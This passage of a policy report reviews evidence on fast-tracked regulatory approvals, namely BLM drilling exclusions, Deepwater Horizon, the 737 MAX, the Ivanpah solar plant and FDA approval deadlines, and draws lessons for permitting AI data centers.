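| Minor-maintenance approval for ineligible work | 4 | 2 |
| Developed-field approval with no supporting NEPA document | 1 | 1 |

Breaches of the Bureau's own guidance were more common. Auditors found at least one file with such a breach in 85 percent of the offices they sampled. In 95 approvals, staff had left out a required sentence saying when the approval would expire. At 17 offices, some files had too little information for the auditors to tell whether the project qualified.

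The Bureau had told staff not to check these projects for extraordinary circumstances, but three offices did so anyway in 21 approvals. The auditors correctly recorded this as noncompliance, even though the offices had done more review than their instructions allowed. Using the number of breaches to measure review quality would therefore lower the ratings of the most careful files in the sample.

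The auditors found no sign that staff had tried to evade the law. They attributed the errors to confusion about a new statute, unclear guidance and a lack of supervision. Headquarters staff acknowledged that nobody reviewed these decisions nationally. Colorado's state office checked its field offices' decisions for a while but missed that two offices had misread the five-year limit.

### Paperwork breaches and hidden harm

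Many of the violations were probably harmless. The Glenwood Springs, Colorado, office approved eight wells on one pad in a single document, and giving each well its own log number might have fixed the violation without further environmental work. The missing expiration sentences matter more than they appear to, because the expiration date keeps staff from approving a well on the basis of an outdated study. Three offices had adopted policies that miscalculated the date, and together they had used the time-limited exclusions 551 times. The auditors found only three cases of work that fell outside the time limit. Two were wells that started a month or two late, and the third was a pipeline that the Rawlins, Wyoming, office approved in 2007 in a corridor dating from 1994.

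Other breaches could have hidden something important. The Price/Moab office in Utah approved 16 wells on eight different leases in one document. Rawlins and Glenwood Springs used the existing-pad exclusion five times at sites without an existing well, where the reasoning that the damage was already done did not apply. Full review of a group of wells might have required an assessment or an impact statement. Bureau officials told GAO that the result would probably have been the same. The auditors agreed that the Bureau would probably still have approved the projects, but thought it might have chosen different locations and conditions.

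In the most troubling cases, the auditors could cite no broken rule. One office signed an environmental assessment for a drilling site nearly two months after it had begun processing 18 more wells there under the existing-pad exclusion. The assessment left out those wells, although staff apparently knew that the company planned to drill them. An official in Pinedale said that adding wells to one field through ordinary review would have required a study of their combined effects, but the exclusions let the office approve them one at a time without it. Completing the file for each well correctly would not have required that study.

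GAO reported serious concerns about environmental harm but did not measure it. The Environmental Protection Agency and others said that ozone had reached or exceeded allowable levels around at least three field offices (Farmington, Pinedale and Vernal), partly because of emissions from wells approved with the exclusions. These offices used the exclusions most. That suggests a link, but busy gas fields tend to have more pollution whichever form of review the wells receive. To isolate the effect of the exclusions, an analyst would need to know how many wells full review would have stopped, moved or fitted with cleaner equipment.

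The Bureau's permit database did not record whether a permit had gone through an exclusion or an assessment, so the auditors could not measure how much time the exclusions saved. For the same reason, no one could have used the database to compare spills or emissions between the two groups. An agency that wants to learn whether a faster route is safe for data centers could avoid this problem by adding one field to its permit records before the first approval.

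Interviews with staff suggest that exclusions weakened the review of an ordinary well only slightly. Most officials said that an exclusion saved only a few hours of staff time, because wildlife biologists and archaeologists did the same analysis as before but wrote less of it down. The Bureau still visited each site and had to comply with the laws on endangered species and historic places. In some cases, however, it did not study combined effects or have to answer public comments, the parts of a review most likely to reveal something the field office does not already know.

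Officials said many offices used the time saved by the exclusions to work on their backlog of drilling permits rather than on inspections. Environmental inspections increased, but GAO could not attribute the increase to the exclusions because the Bureau had also hired about 200 people, including inspectors, under the 2005 law.

### The dispute over extraordinary circumstances

The checklist that three offices used contrary to instructions was later the subject of two lawsuits. Congress had written that these activities "shall be subject to a rebuttable presumption" that an exclusion applies, but did not explain how to rebut it. Interior thought a challenger had to show that the project failed the exclusion's own conditions, for instance because the last drilling on the pad had been six years earlier. Environmental groups thought a challenger could also point to extraordinary circumstances,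 as with an ordinary exclusion.

Interior argued that Congress had created these exclusions by statute, so the usual regulations did not govern them, and that earlier NEPA documents had dealt with unusual features of the area. The second argument is stronger for small-footprint approvals, which require an earlier study of the site, than for existing-pad approvals, which require none.

The dispute led preservation and environmental groups to sue in August 2008 over Nine Mile Canyon, Utah, which has thousands of ancient rock art images. They argued that the Bureau should have considered the dust that drilling traffic would throw onto the art. The Bureau replied that it had studied the dust and had required companies to suppress it. In a March 2010 settlement, the Bureau agreed to stop using the exclusions where extraordinary circumstances were present.

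Two months later, the Bureau issued an instruction to its field offices that went further than the settlement. Staff had to check every excluded project for extraordinary circumstances. They could use the existing-pad exclusion only if an earlier document had adequately analyzed the specific site, and they could no longer base a developed-field approval on a land use plan alone. Congress had allowed staff to rely on those plans, but one Bureau official wrote that doing so was "perhaps, not the best thing to do." The changes addressed most of the gaps the auditors had found.

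An industry group, the Western Energy Alliance, sued, and in August 2011 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming blocked those three changes nationwide, along with similar Forest Service guidance (*Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar*). The judge held that the instruction was a binding rule that reversed the Bureau's earlier practice, and that the agencies should have notified the public and allowed comment before adopting it. The judge declined to decide whether staff had to check for extraordinary circumstances, or whether the Bureau could require it.

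WyoFile's *Judge Freudenthal rules in favor of categorical exclusions for oil and gas* reports that a government lawyer had argued that Congress never meant the exclusions to replace site-specific analysis. The ruling did not resolve that argument either.

A month after the ruling, Gaffigan updated Congress on GAO's behalf in *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2011). The testimony included no new sample of files, so it doesn't show whether compliance had improved. Gaffigan reported that the Bureau had drafted a second instruction, with standard forms for each exclusion, but that the ruling had put this one in doubt too. At the same hearing, the Bureau's Mike Pool promised new guidelines with an extensive public comment period, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BLM plans new guidelines for oil and gas categorical exclusions* (2011). The Bureau of Land Management later issued another instruction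 on the exclusions, *IM 2012-110*.

In 2020 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, settled the same question for a different statute. It held in *Wild Watershed v. Hurlocker* that the Forest Service did not have to check for extraordinary circumstances before using an exclusion that Congress had written for forest thinning, according to the *NEPA Cases Law Update 2020 Annual Report* from NAEP, the professional association of environmental reviewers. The court relied on the text and structure of that law. Under the same approach, the wording of each new exclusion in the 2026 Act would determine whether agencies must make this check, and they could be free to skip it if Congress leaves out the requirement.

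If an agency later adds a security check to a data center exclusion through an internal memo, a court can strike down the check without considering whether it was a good idea, as happened in the Wyoming case.

### When staff applied exclusions correctly

Exclusions were easier to use when their criteria were clear. Officials said the existing-pad exclusion was easy to use where companies drilled several wells from one pad, because anyone could see whether the pad was there. The exclusion for "maintenance of a minor activity" was less clear. Several offices avoided it because they did not understand it, while others used it to approve gas storage wells and a water pipeline. NAEP reports that in 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected an agency's attempt to fit a large project to remove fire-damaged trees near forest roads into a similarly worded exclusion for road "repair and maintenance."

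The forms an office used also affected how well it followed the law. Staff in Bakersfield, California, copied a recent approval and replaced the project details, which also copied any errors. Farmington had a form that listed the conditions for each exclusion, with blanks for the supporting document and its date. The office also had a recent impact statement and repeatedly handled the same kind of well. GAO found no violations of the law there, although it read only five of the office's files. But Farmington's plan had put off the site analysis that the exclusion then allowed the office to skip, so an auditor could have learned very little about the wells' effects from its files, even though they were in better legal order than most.

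Some offices posted their approvals under categorical exclusions online, while Pinedale and Price/Moab made people file Freedom of Information Act requests to learn which wells had been approved that way. People generally had 20 days to ask the Bureau's state director to review a drilling permit, so they could miss the deadline before they knew there was anything to challenge. The 2026 Act's 150-day limit on lawsuits makes prompt disclosure more important.

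Road agencies work under better conditions than the Bureau's field offices did. Federal highway regulations list specific jobs that qualify for exclusions, such as bicycle lanes, noise barriers and road signs, which state transportation departments do regularly. A state can take over the Federal Highway Administration's responsibility for NEPA reviews if it agrees to answer for its decisions in federal court. The federal agency then audits the state during the early years. Auditors have generally found that states were carrying out their duties as agreed but had errors in records and procedure to correct. The audits mainly check whether staff followed the process, so they provide little evidence about harm.

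In 2018 GAO found that the time savings California and Texas had reported from taking over these reviews were questionable, partly because it is hard to establish a sound baseline for comparison.

An agency could set up most of what the road agencies have for data centers, including a specific list of eligible work, trained staff and regular outside audits. It could not quickly build up a long record of similar projects, because companies are building few frontier compute facilities and the equipment inside them keeps changing. Fences, access roads and replacement wires on those sites are familiar enough for an exclusion, but the arrangements for guarding an AI model's weights or shutting down its computing are not.

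## What inquiries into accidents and failed projects found

GAO's auditors started with the files on excluded wells and could not tell whether the shortcuts had caused harm. Accident investigators start with a known harm and go back through the approvals to find what nobody checked. Their reports are the most detailed evidence on whether a better review would have prevented harm.

Investigators have studied an oil well that an agency exempted from further review and an airliner whose manufacturer did much of the checking for the government. Officials also rushed a solar plant through a full impact statement. The plant caused no disaster, but construction crews soon found errors in the review.

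### An oil well under an exclusion

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that then oversaw offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan in 2009 under a categorical exclusion.

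The agency had studied drilling in the Gulf before that, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010). In April 2007 the agency finished two impact statements, one for the national five-year leasing program and one for 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf. That October it wrote an environmental assessment for the sale that included BP's block and found no new significant effects. Each document relied on the one before, a practice that agencies call tiering.

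When BP submitted its plan, the law gave the agency at most 30 days to decide. Staff applied one exclusion to the plan and a second to each of four drilling permits. The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. The agency approved the last permit, for a change to the well, on the same day BP applied for it, April 15, 2010, five days before the explosion.

The exclusion for exploration plans did not cover facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or those using "new or unusual technology." The definition did not distinguish between 1,000 and 5,000 feet of water, even though drilling a well at 1,000 feet provides little knowledge of how to stop a leak at 5,000. Companies drilled 3,754 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water between 1974 and 2010, so an official could fairly have called deep water tested.

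Staff who checked whether the plan qualified looked for fixed features that drilling might damage, such as marine sanctuaries and shipwrecks. They did not analyze spills or blowouts, because the lease-sale documents had already covered those. BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Another section of the agency compared that figure with BP's statement that it could respond to a spill of 300,000 barrels a day, but the worst-case figure never appeared in the NEPA documents. The largest spill class in the lease-sale statement began at 10,000 barrels, which BP's worst case would have passed in about an hour and a half.

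### The longer reviews had missed it too

The case for blaming the exclusion must account for the two impact statements that preceded it. The lease-sale statement described large spills as "low-probability events" but put the chance of at least one offshore spill of 1,000 barrels or more at 69 to 86 percent over 40 years. It anticipated that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching shore and do "minimal" harm. It cited a Norwegian experiment in 844 meters of water, a little over half the depth at Macondo, and assumed that ordinary cleanup methods would work once the oil surfaced. Its estimate of spill probability used only spills in U.S. waters, which left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months.

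The agency had done better in a less formal document, a 2000 environmental assessment of deepwater drilling in general, which included an estimate that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days. BP needed 87 days to stop the flow at Macondo. The assessment recommended further study of where the oil would go, but the officials who signed the decision judged that none of the suggested studies was important enough to hold up drilling. Researchers later published several studies on these subjects, but the 2007 documents did not incorporate them.

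The safety record reassured officials. According to the 2000 assessment, companies had started 901 deepwater wells in the Gulf from 1971 to 1995 without a major blowout. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is compatible with a true rate as high as one major blowout in 300 wells. Companies drilled over 2,800 more deepwater wells by 2010, and at that rate nine or ten would have had a major blowout. The real rate was much lower, but nobody could have known that from the record in 2000.

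The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* notes that the agency appears to have followed its own procedure. The same staff, using the same assumptions, would therefore probably have written a reassuring impact statement for BP's plan too. An essay in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Heads in Sand, Oil in Water* similarly argues that requiring worst-case analysis does not ensure that anyone does it properly.

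A full NEPA review would almost certainly not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created in May 2010, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. One mistake involved a pressure test of the cement seal. According to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, the Commission found that no federal regulation set basic procedures for that test or defined a passing result. An official reviewing an exploration plan a year earlier could not have foreseen how a crew would interpret the test. An engineering standard, enforced by an inspector, would have had a much better chance of preventing the accident.

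Better review might still have reduced the damage. The National Commission described industry and government as "woefully unprepared" to contain the well, and companies organized two groups to provide containment equipment only after the spill. The agency already had BP's worst-case estimate of 162,000 barrels a day and its own staff's estimate that stopping a blowout would take 60 to 120 days. Multiplying the two gives 10 to 19 million barrels, more than twice what escaped. An employee who had to write even a short assessment of this well would have had a reason to combine those figures and ask where the capping equipment was. It is uncertain whether anyone would have asked, but the exclusion removed the only stage at which an employee would have had to write about a spill from this particular well.

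The National Commission called the breakdown of offshore environmental review "systemic," and exclusions from detailed review were only part of it. The 2007 environmental impact statement for lease sales covered more than 87 million acres, too large an area for much site-specific analysis. Companies then made high bids totaling almost $3.7 billion at a 2008 sale in the central Gulf, before anyone had studied individual sites closely. The Interior Department's budget for environmental studies peaked at about $55 million in 1976 and stayed below $20 million for most of the 1990s and 2000s, while drilling moved into deeper water.

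The Commission wanted Congress to extend the 30-day deadline to 60 days. It also wanted the agency to treat a plan as submitted only when its contents and supporting analyses were complete. The second change would probably have mattered more, because the review period would not have started until the difficult studies were finished.

### The device of last resort

The blowout preventer at Macondo did not seal the well. It was a tall stack of valves and steel blades on top of the well, on the seabed. The valves in a blowout preventer can close around the drill pipe, and the blades can cut through the pipe and seal the well. The National Commission called the device "the last line of defense against loss of well control," and it had given offshore regulators and companies a reason to think that a blowout would not become a catastrophe.

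The crew began closing parts of the device only after gas had passed it and entered the long pipe up to the rig. Forensic engineers who examined the recovered device for the government concluded that the force of the flowing well had bent the drill pipe out of position, so the blades could not cut it cleanly. Routine tests could not reveal this problem because they were run with the pipe centered and the well not flowing, conditions the accident had changed.

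Suppose that one well in 1,000 loses control and the blowout preventer works 99 percent of the time in routine tests. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one catastrophe per 100,000 wells. If the preventer works only half the time in a real blowout, the rate is one in 2,000, or 50 times as high. An analyst who uses the test figure will conclude that a catastrophe is too unlikely to study.

In 2000, officials decided that further deepwater studies could wait, partly because the government already required extensive measures to prevent and respond to spills. They thus treated the safeguards as a reason to delay studying what would happen if those safeguards failed.

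The National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, also studied the accident. According to E&P's *Deepwater Horizon Disaster Could Drive BOP Redesign*, their *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) recommended better preventers but did not treat them as enough. It also recommended training crews to use them in an emergency and keeping capping equipment ready nearby.

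An emergency-shutdown requirement for an AI data center would depend on similar assumptions. An operator might show every six months that it can cut the computing load within ten minutes, at a quiet time, with its most experienced staff on duty and its network working normally. A real emergency might involve an intruder who controls that network, or a manager who hesitates to stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A useful drill would include some of those conditions, and the facility would need a way to cut power that works even if the network is compromised. Reviewers should still ask what happens if the shutdown fails.

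### An airliner whose maker did the checking

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, after a review that the government had shortened mainly by delegating parts of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that airliners meet safety standards, but for decades it has authorized manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid these representatives, but they also had a duty to the FAA. Boeing also sought approval for the MAX as a modified 737 rather than as a new airplane, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed.

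One change was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the airplane handled. The version Boeing first described to the FAA would act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on a reading from a single sensor, and could act repeatedly if that sensor kept giving a false reading.

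The FAA had based its view of MCAS on the weaker version, which seemed a minor addition that Boeing could safely assess. When Boeing made the system more powerful, it did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment, and no rule automatically required the FAA to review the system again. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel that included regulators from several other countries, found that Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function in its documents, and different groups at the agency saw different pieces of it.

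In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA."

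The investigators had better evidence here than at Macondo that a fuller review would have caught the problem, because someone at Boeing had already noticed it. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one of Boeing's authorized representatives raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS. The representative did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but a test pilot in a Boeing simulator took more than ten in 2012.

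The international panel thought FAA staff would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had understood what the software did. An independent reviewer who had seen the 2016 design and the simulator result would have had strong grounds to object. At Macondo, by contrast, reviewers at every level had accepted a mistaken assumption.

Keeping the assessment in government hands might not have been enough, because the FAA did not act quickly enough even after it knew about MCAS. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, its staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told airlines how pilots should respond, and it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months after that estimate.

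Agencies will be tempted to delegate certification of frontier compute facilities, because the companies that build them employ most of the people who understand them. The 737 MAX case suggests that an agency should worry most about what happens after it decides which items to delegate. For example, an agency might approve a shutdown system in which technicians cut power by hand, and let the operator certify the details. A year later, the operator could give the job to software that also decides whether an alarm is genuine. Each step might look like an ordinary upgrade, yet the government would never have assessed the system that now protects the site. A permit condition could require the operator to report any change in what can trigger or block a shutdown, so that the agency could reassess the system. The operator's safety staff would also need a way to reach the agency without going through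 their managers.

### A solar plant and its tortoises

The Ivanpah solar plant stands on public land in California's Mojave Desert, where mirrors focus sunlight on three towers to make steam. The Interior Department fast-tracked it along with other renewable energy projects whose developers hoped to start building by the end of 2010 to qualify for federal stimulus money. The Bureau of Land Management still wrote a full environmental impact statement, but on a shortened schedule, and approved the project in October 2010. A late decision could have cost the developers the stimulus money.

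The site was habitat for the desert tortoise, a threatened species. Reviewers knew this and examined it at length, but expected crews clearing the land to find at most a few dozen animals. The crews eventually found more than 100. In April 2011 the Bureau suspended work on part of the site because the company was about to exceed the number of tortoises that its federal wildlife approval allowed it to move. The Fish and Wildlife Service reconsidered its opinion, and in June the Bureau let work resume.

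More time might have produced a better estimate. Desert tortoises spend most of their lives in burrows and come out less in dry years, so surveyors who walk a site in one or two springs can miss many of them. More survey seasons would have reduced the error, though they would not have guaranteed a good count. A longer impact statement based on the same surveys would have contained the same mistake.

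Ivanpah differs from the other cases in what happened after the mistake. The wildlife approval set a limit, biologists counted animals as they found them, and an agency stopped work when the count neared the limit, without anyone having to prove that the original review was negligent. If the approval had only required the company to disclose its best estimate, construction could have continued.

The limit corrected how the company built the plant, but it came too late to affect the choice of site. The company had already started building, so moving to a site with fewer tortoises was no longer realistic. It had to relocate the tortoises and care for them instead, and the project the Bureau had approved still went ahead.

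A permit for a data center could include similar limits. Suppose a company tells reviewers that 40 people will have physical access to the servers that hold its most valuable models, and the reviewers judge the security plan adequate on that basis. The permit could require a new security review if the number passes 60. This condition would be useful even if the first review was hurried, provided that somebody keeps count and the agency is willing to halt work. Conditions like this would be less useful for decisions that are hard to reverse once construction begins, such as where to put the building.

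### Only the failures get a report

These cases show how a shortened review can miss something, but not how often that happens, because governments investigate disasters, not ordinary projects. No commission has studied the thousands of deepwater wells that did not blow out, or the many aircraft parts that manufacturers' employees approved correctly. The FAA relied on this kind of delegation during decades in which flying became much safer. Delegation may not have caused the improvement, but judging it by the MAX alone leaves out most of its record.

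Finding a fast approval behind an accident is also weak evidence on its own, because most approvals are fast. In August 2010 the Interior Department said it would restrict exclusions for offshore drilling, but it did not end them. The environmental law group Earthjustice reported, in a petition against the practice, that Interior's offshore agency approved about 600 development plans in the Gulf from 2018 through 2022 and used the exclusion for about 560 of them. If a serious accident had struck one of those 600 projects at random, there would have been a 93 percent chance that the project had been approved with an exclusion, even if exclusions made no difference to safety. The agency used the exclusion for only about a quarter of some 400 exploration plans it approved, so finding one behind an accident there would be more informative, though a single accident would still prove little.

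Hindsight adds another bias by making the 2000 assessment look prescient after Macondo. Agencies' files contain many recommendations for further study, most of which concern dangers that never materialize. An official who followed them all would have delayed a great deal of drilling, with no way to tell beforehand which delays were worthwhile. Inquiries also rarely examine the harm caused by delay, such as when a transmission line opens four years late.

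The investigations also had limits. The National Commission had about six months and no power to issue subpoenas, and engineers were still examining the blowout preventer when it reported. The Council on Environmental Quality said it had not tried to judge whether the agency's analyses for Macondo were adequate in substance, so its review is better evidence about procedure than about what a good analysis would have found. The majority party's staff wrote the 737 MAX report, although the inspector general and the international panel supported much of its account.

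Both major inquiries warned against looking for a single cause. The National Commission quoted the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*: "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways." Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quoted the House staff's conclusion that the crashes were not "the result of a singular failure." If an accident requires several mistakes at once, restoring one skipped review might prevent it or might change nothing. An inquiry can identify the mistakes, but it usually can't determine how much each one was to blame.

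Inquiries work best when the failure is obvious, as with an oil spill, a plane crash or a tortoise in the path of a bulldozer. The theft of an AI model's weights could go unnoticed, because copying them leaves the original files in place and the servers running as before. If a spy copied the weights from a data center that had received only a limited security review, there might be nothing to prompt an inquiry, and the site would be recorded as a fast approval that had gone well.

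## What statistical studies of drug approval deadlines found

Researchers can calculate failure rates from drug approval records, which they cannot do from accident inquiries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether each new medicine may go on sale in the United States. For most recent drugs, researchers can find the date the company applied, the deadline for a decision and the date of approval. The FDA also records what happens after approval, including stronger warnings and withdrawals from the market. These records cover hundreds of broadly similar decisions with years of follow-up, and no permitting agency has a comparable set.

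### How the review clock works

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and its critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set out a bargain between the agency, Congress and the companies. Companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers and decide 90 percent of applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improve on existing products. Other drugs had a 12-month deadline, which became 10 months after 1997.

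KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to the article, but the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed them. Once a drug is late, it no longer counts toward the target, so reviewers have less reason to hurry. They can also meet the deadline by rejecting an application, which often sends the work back to the company.

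*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* describes several other faster routes at the FDA. Priority review shortens the deadline, which leaves the agency less time to examine the evidence. Fast track and breakthrough status give a company more contact with FDA staff and let it submit its application in parts. Accelerated approval mainly affects how much the FDA knows about a drug, because it lets the agency rely on less direct evidence, such as whether a tumor shrank rather than whether patients lived longer. Breakthrough drugs can also be approved on preliminary evidence.

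### Approvals that pile up before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials objected to the data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers corrected it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, covers a longer period and provides better evidence.

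An analysis of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 first tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight, its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. Priority drugs submitted before the 1992 law showed no such peak. For other drugs, the chance of approval peaked in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline was shortened to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

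The safety comparison covered 337 drugs submitted from 1993 on. The researchers compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

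The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is more alarming but much less certain. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the data are consistent with either a modest increase in withdrawals or an enormous one. Deadline approvals also led to more safety alerts.

Selection could also explain these results, since difficult drugs may take until the deadline and have more problems however long anyone studies them. The researchers compared deadline approvals with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before 1992, when no deadline fell in those months, and the results held up. This comparison helps but doesn't rule out selection, because a deadline causes some hard cases that would once have taken 20 months to be approved in month 12, and those drugs might have caused the same trouble anyway.

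The researchers suggest that haste matters because of the work done at the end of a review, when FDA staff consult outside experts and decide what the label will tell doctors about doses and dangers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process." Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. It is less clear whether drugs approved just before a deadline got fewer committee reviews than other approved drugs, since the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. If this explanation is right, the FDA may often have been right to approve a drug but given doctors the wrong instructions for using it.

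### Some of the quickest reviews did best

Nicholas Downing and colleagues ran another test in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (*JAMA*, 2017), following all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. According to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, the drugs had 123 safety events by February 2017: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The study overlaps with Carpenter's for drugs approved through 2007, so the two are only partly independent.

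The results are rate ratios, which are easier to judge when converted to counts. The 222 drugs had a median follow-up of 11.7 years, or about 2,600 drug-years in total, so 123 events works out to 4.7 per 100 drug-years. At that rate, 100 drugs followed for ten years would have about 47 events. That average includes the riskier groups, so suppose that 100 drugs in the comparison group would have 40 over the same period.

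| Group | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Events per 100 drugs in ten years, against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 (1.15–4.21) | 88 (46–168) |
| Approved near the deadline | 1.90 (1.19–3.05) | 76 (48–122) |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 (0.24–0.87) | 18 (10–35) |

A rate ratio of 1.90 means 76 events where there would otherwise have been 40. Given the confidence interval, the data are compatible with 8 to 82 extra events. If the 36 extra events had the same mix as the study's 123, most would be new warnings and only about one would be a withdrawal.

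In the last row, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, which is evidence against the view that speed itself is dangerous. Hurrying didn't necessarily make these drugs safer. Reviewers can approve a drug quickly when its benefits are large and its trials are clean, so the quick group probably contained many of the easy cases. Still, a short review alone is weak evidence that somebody skipped something.

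A six-month deadline falls at about 180 days, so a priority drug approved on its last permitted day belongs to both of the table's bottom two rows. If the effects multiply, as they normally do in models of this kind, its expected rate is 1.90 times 0.46, or 0.87 of the comparison rate. That drug would then look no worse than a standard drug approved without a rush. The extra risk is easiest to see among standard drugs approved just before their deadline, after most of a year in review.

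### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Reviewers also seem to rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia and finds that regulators approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. December accounts for 15 percent of American approvals, about twice the share of an average month. Approvals also bunch at the ends of months, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers call this behavior "desk-clearing." The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so the December surge doesn't help it reach an annual total.

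Drugs approved in December later drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The estimate is clearer in the European data than in the American data. In the American data, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. December drugs did even worse in years when regulators made an unusually large share of their approvals that month.

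Cohen and colleagues tested several rival explanations for why drugs approved in December had more adverse reports. These drugs were no more novel than others, so regulators don't seem to have been saving their hardest cases for last. Companies don't seem to have timed risky applications to fall due at the busiest moment either, because drugs whose official deadline fell in December, whether or not the FDA met it, had no more adverse reports than the rest.

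The paper's estimate that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year deserves less weight. The low figure comes from multiplying 77 drugs approved in December by about 1,200 reports each, taking 20 percent of that as excess, and counting the 7.6 percent of reports that involve a death. Anyone can file such a report on suspicion, and a patient who died while taking a drug did not necessarily die because of it. The researchers also point out that patients gain from getting good drugs sooner, a benefit their data cannot measure.

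### Being quick and being forced to finish

Together these studies suggest that the reason a review ended matters more than its length. A reviewer who approves a drug in month five probably has no questions left, but one who approves a drug on the last day of month ten may only have run out of time. The later approval is more worrying, even though the review took twice as long and the file may look equally complete.

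Some researchers question whether deadlines cause the harm. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received boxed warnings. If deadlines had made reviews much worse in general, that rate should have risen. The conflicting results could both be explained if the new reviewers funded by the fees improved most reviews while the deadline made a few worse, or if deadlines only moved risky drugs into the final months without making any of them riskier. The published comparisons cannot fully separate these possibilities.

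FDA officials have offered a more general objection. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for information in the original applications that predicted later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Priority review and an initial boxed warning did, but most other easily measured information did not. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems, in which case an extra month of review would not have helped. However, they could test only what was easy to quantify, which leaves out how carefully reviewers debated a dose or a warning.

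Deadlines almost certainly changed when the FDA acted. It seems more likely than not that they also made some approvals less safe, since two research groups found this using different methods and the December results point the same way. Downing's near-doubling is a more believable estimate of the effect than Carpenter's sevenfold figure, because it is based on 123 events rather than a few withdrawals.

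### Fast routes and thin evidence

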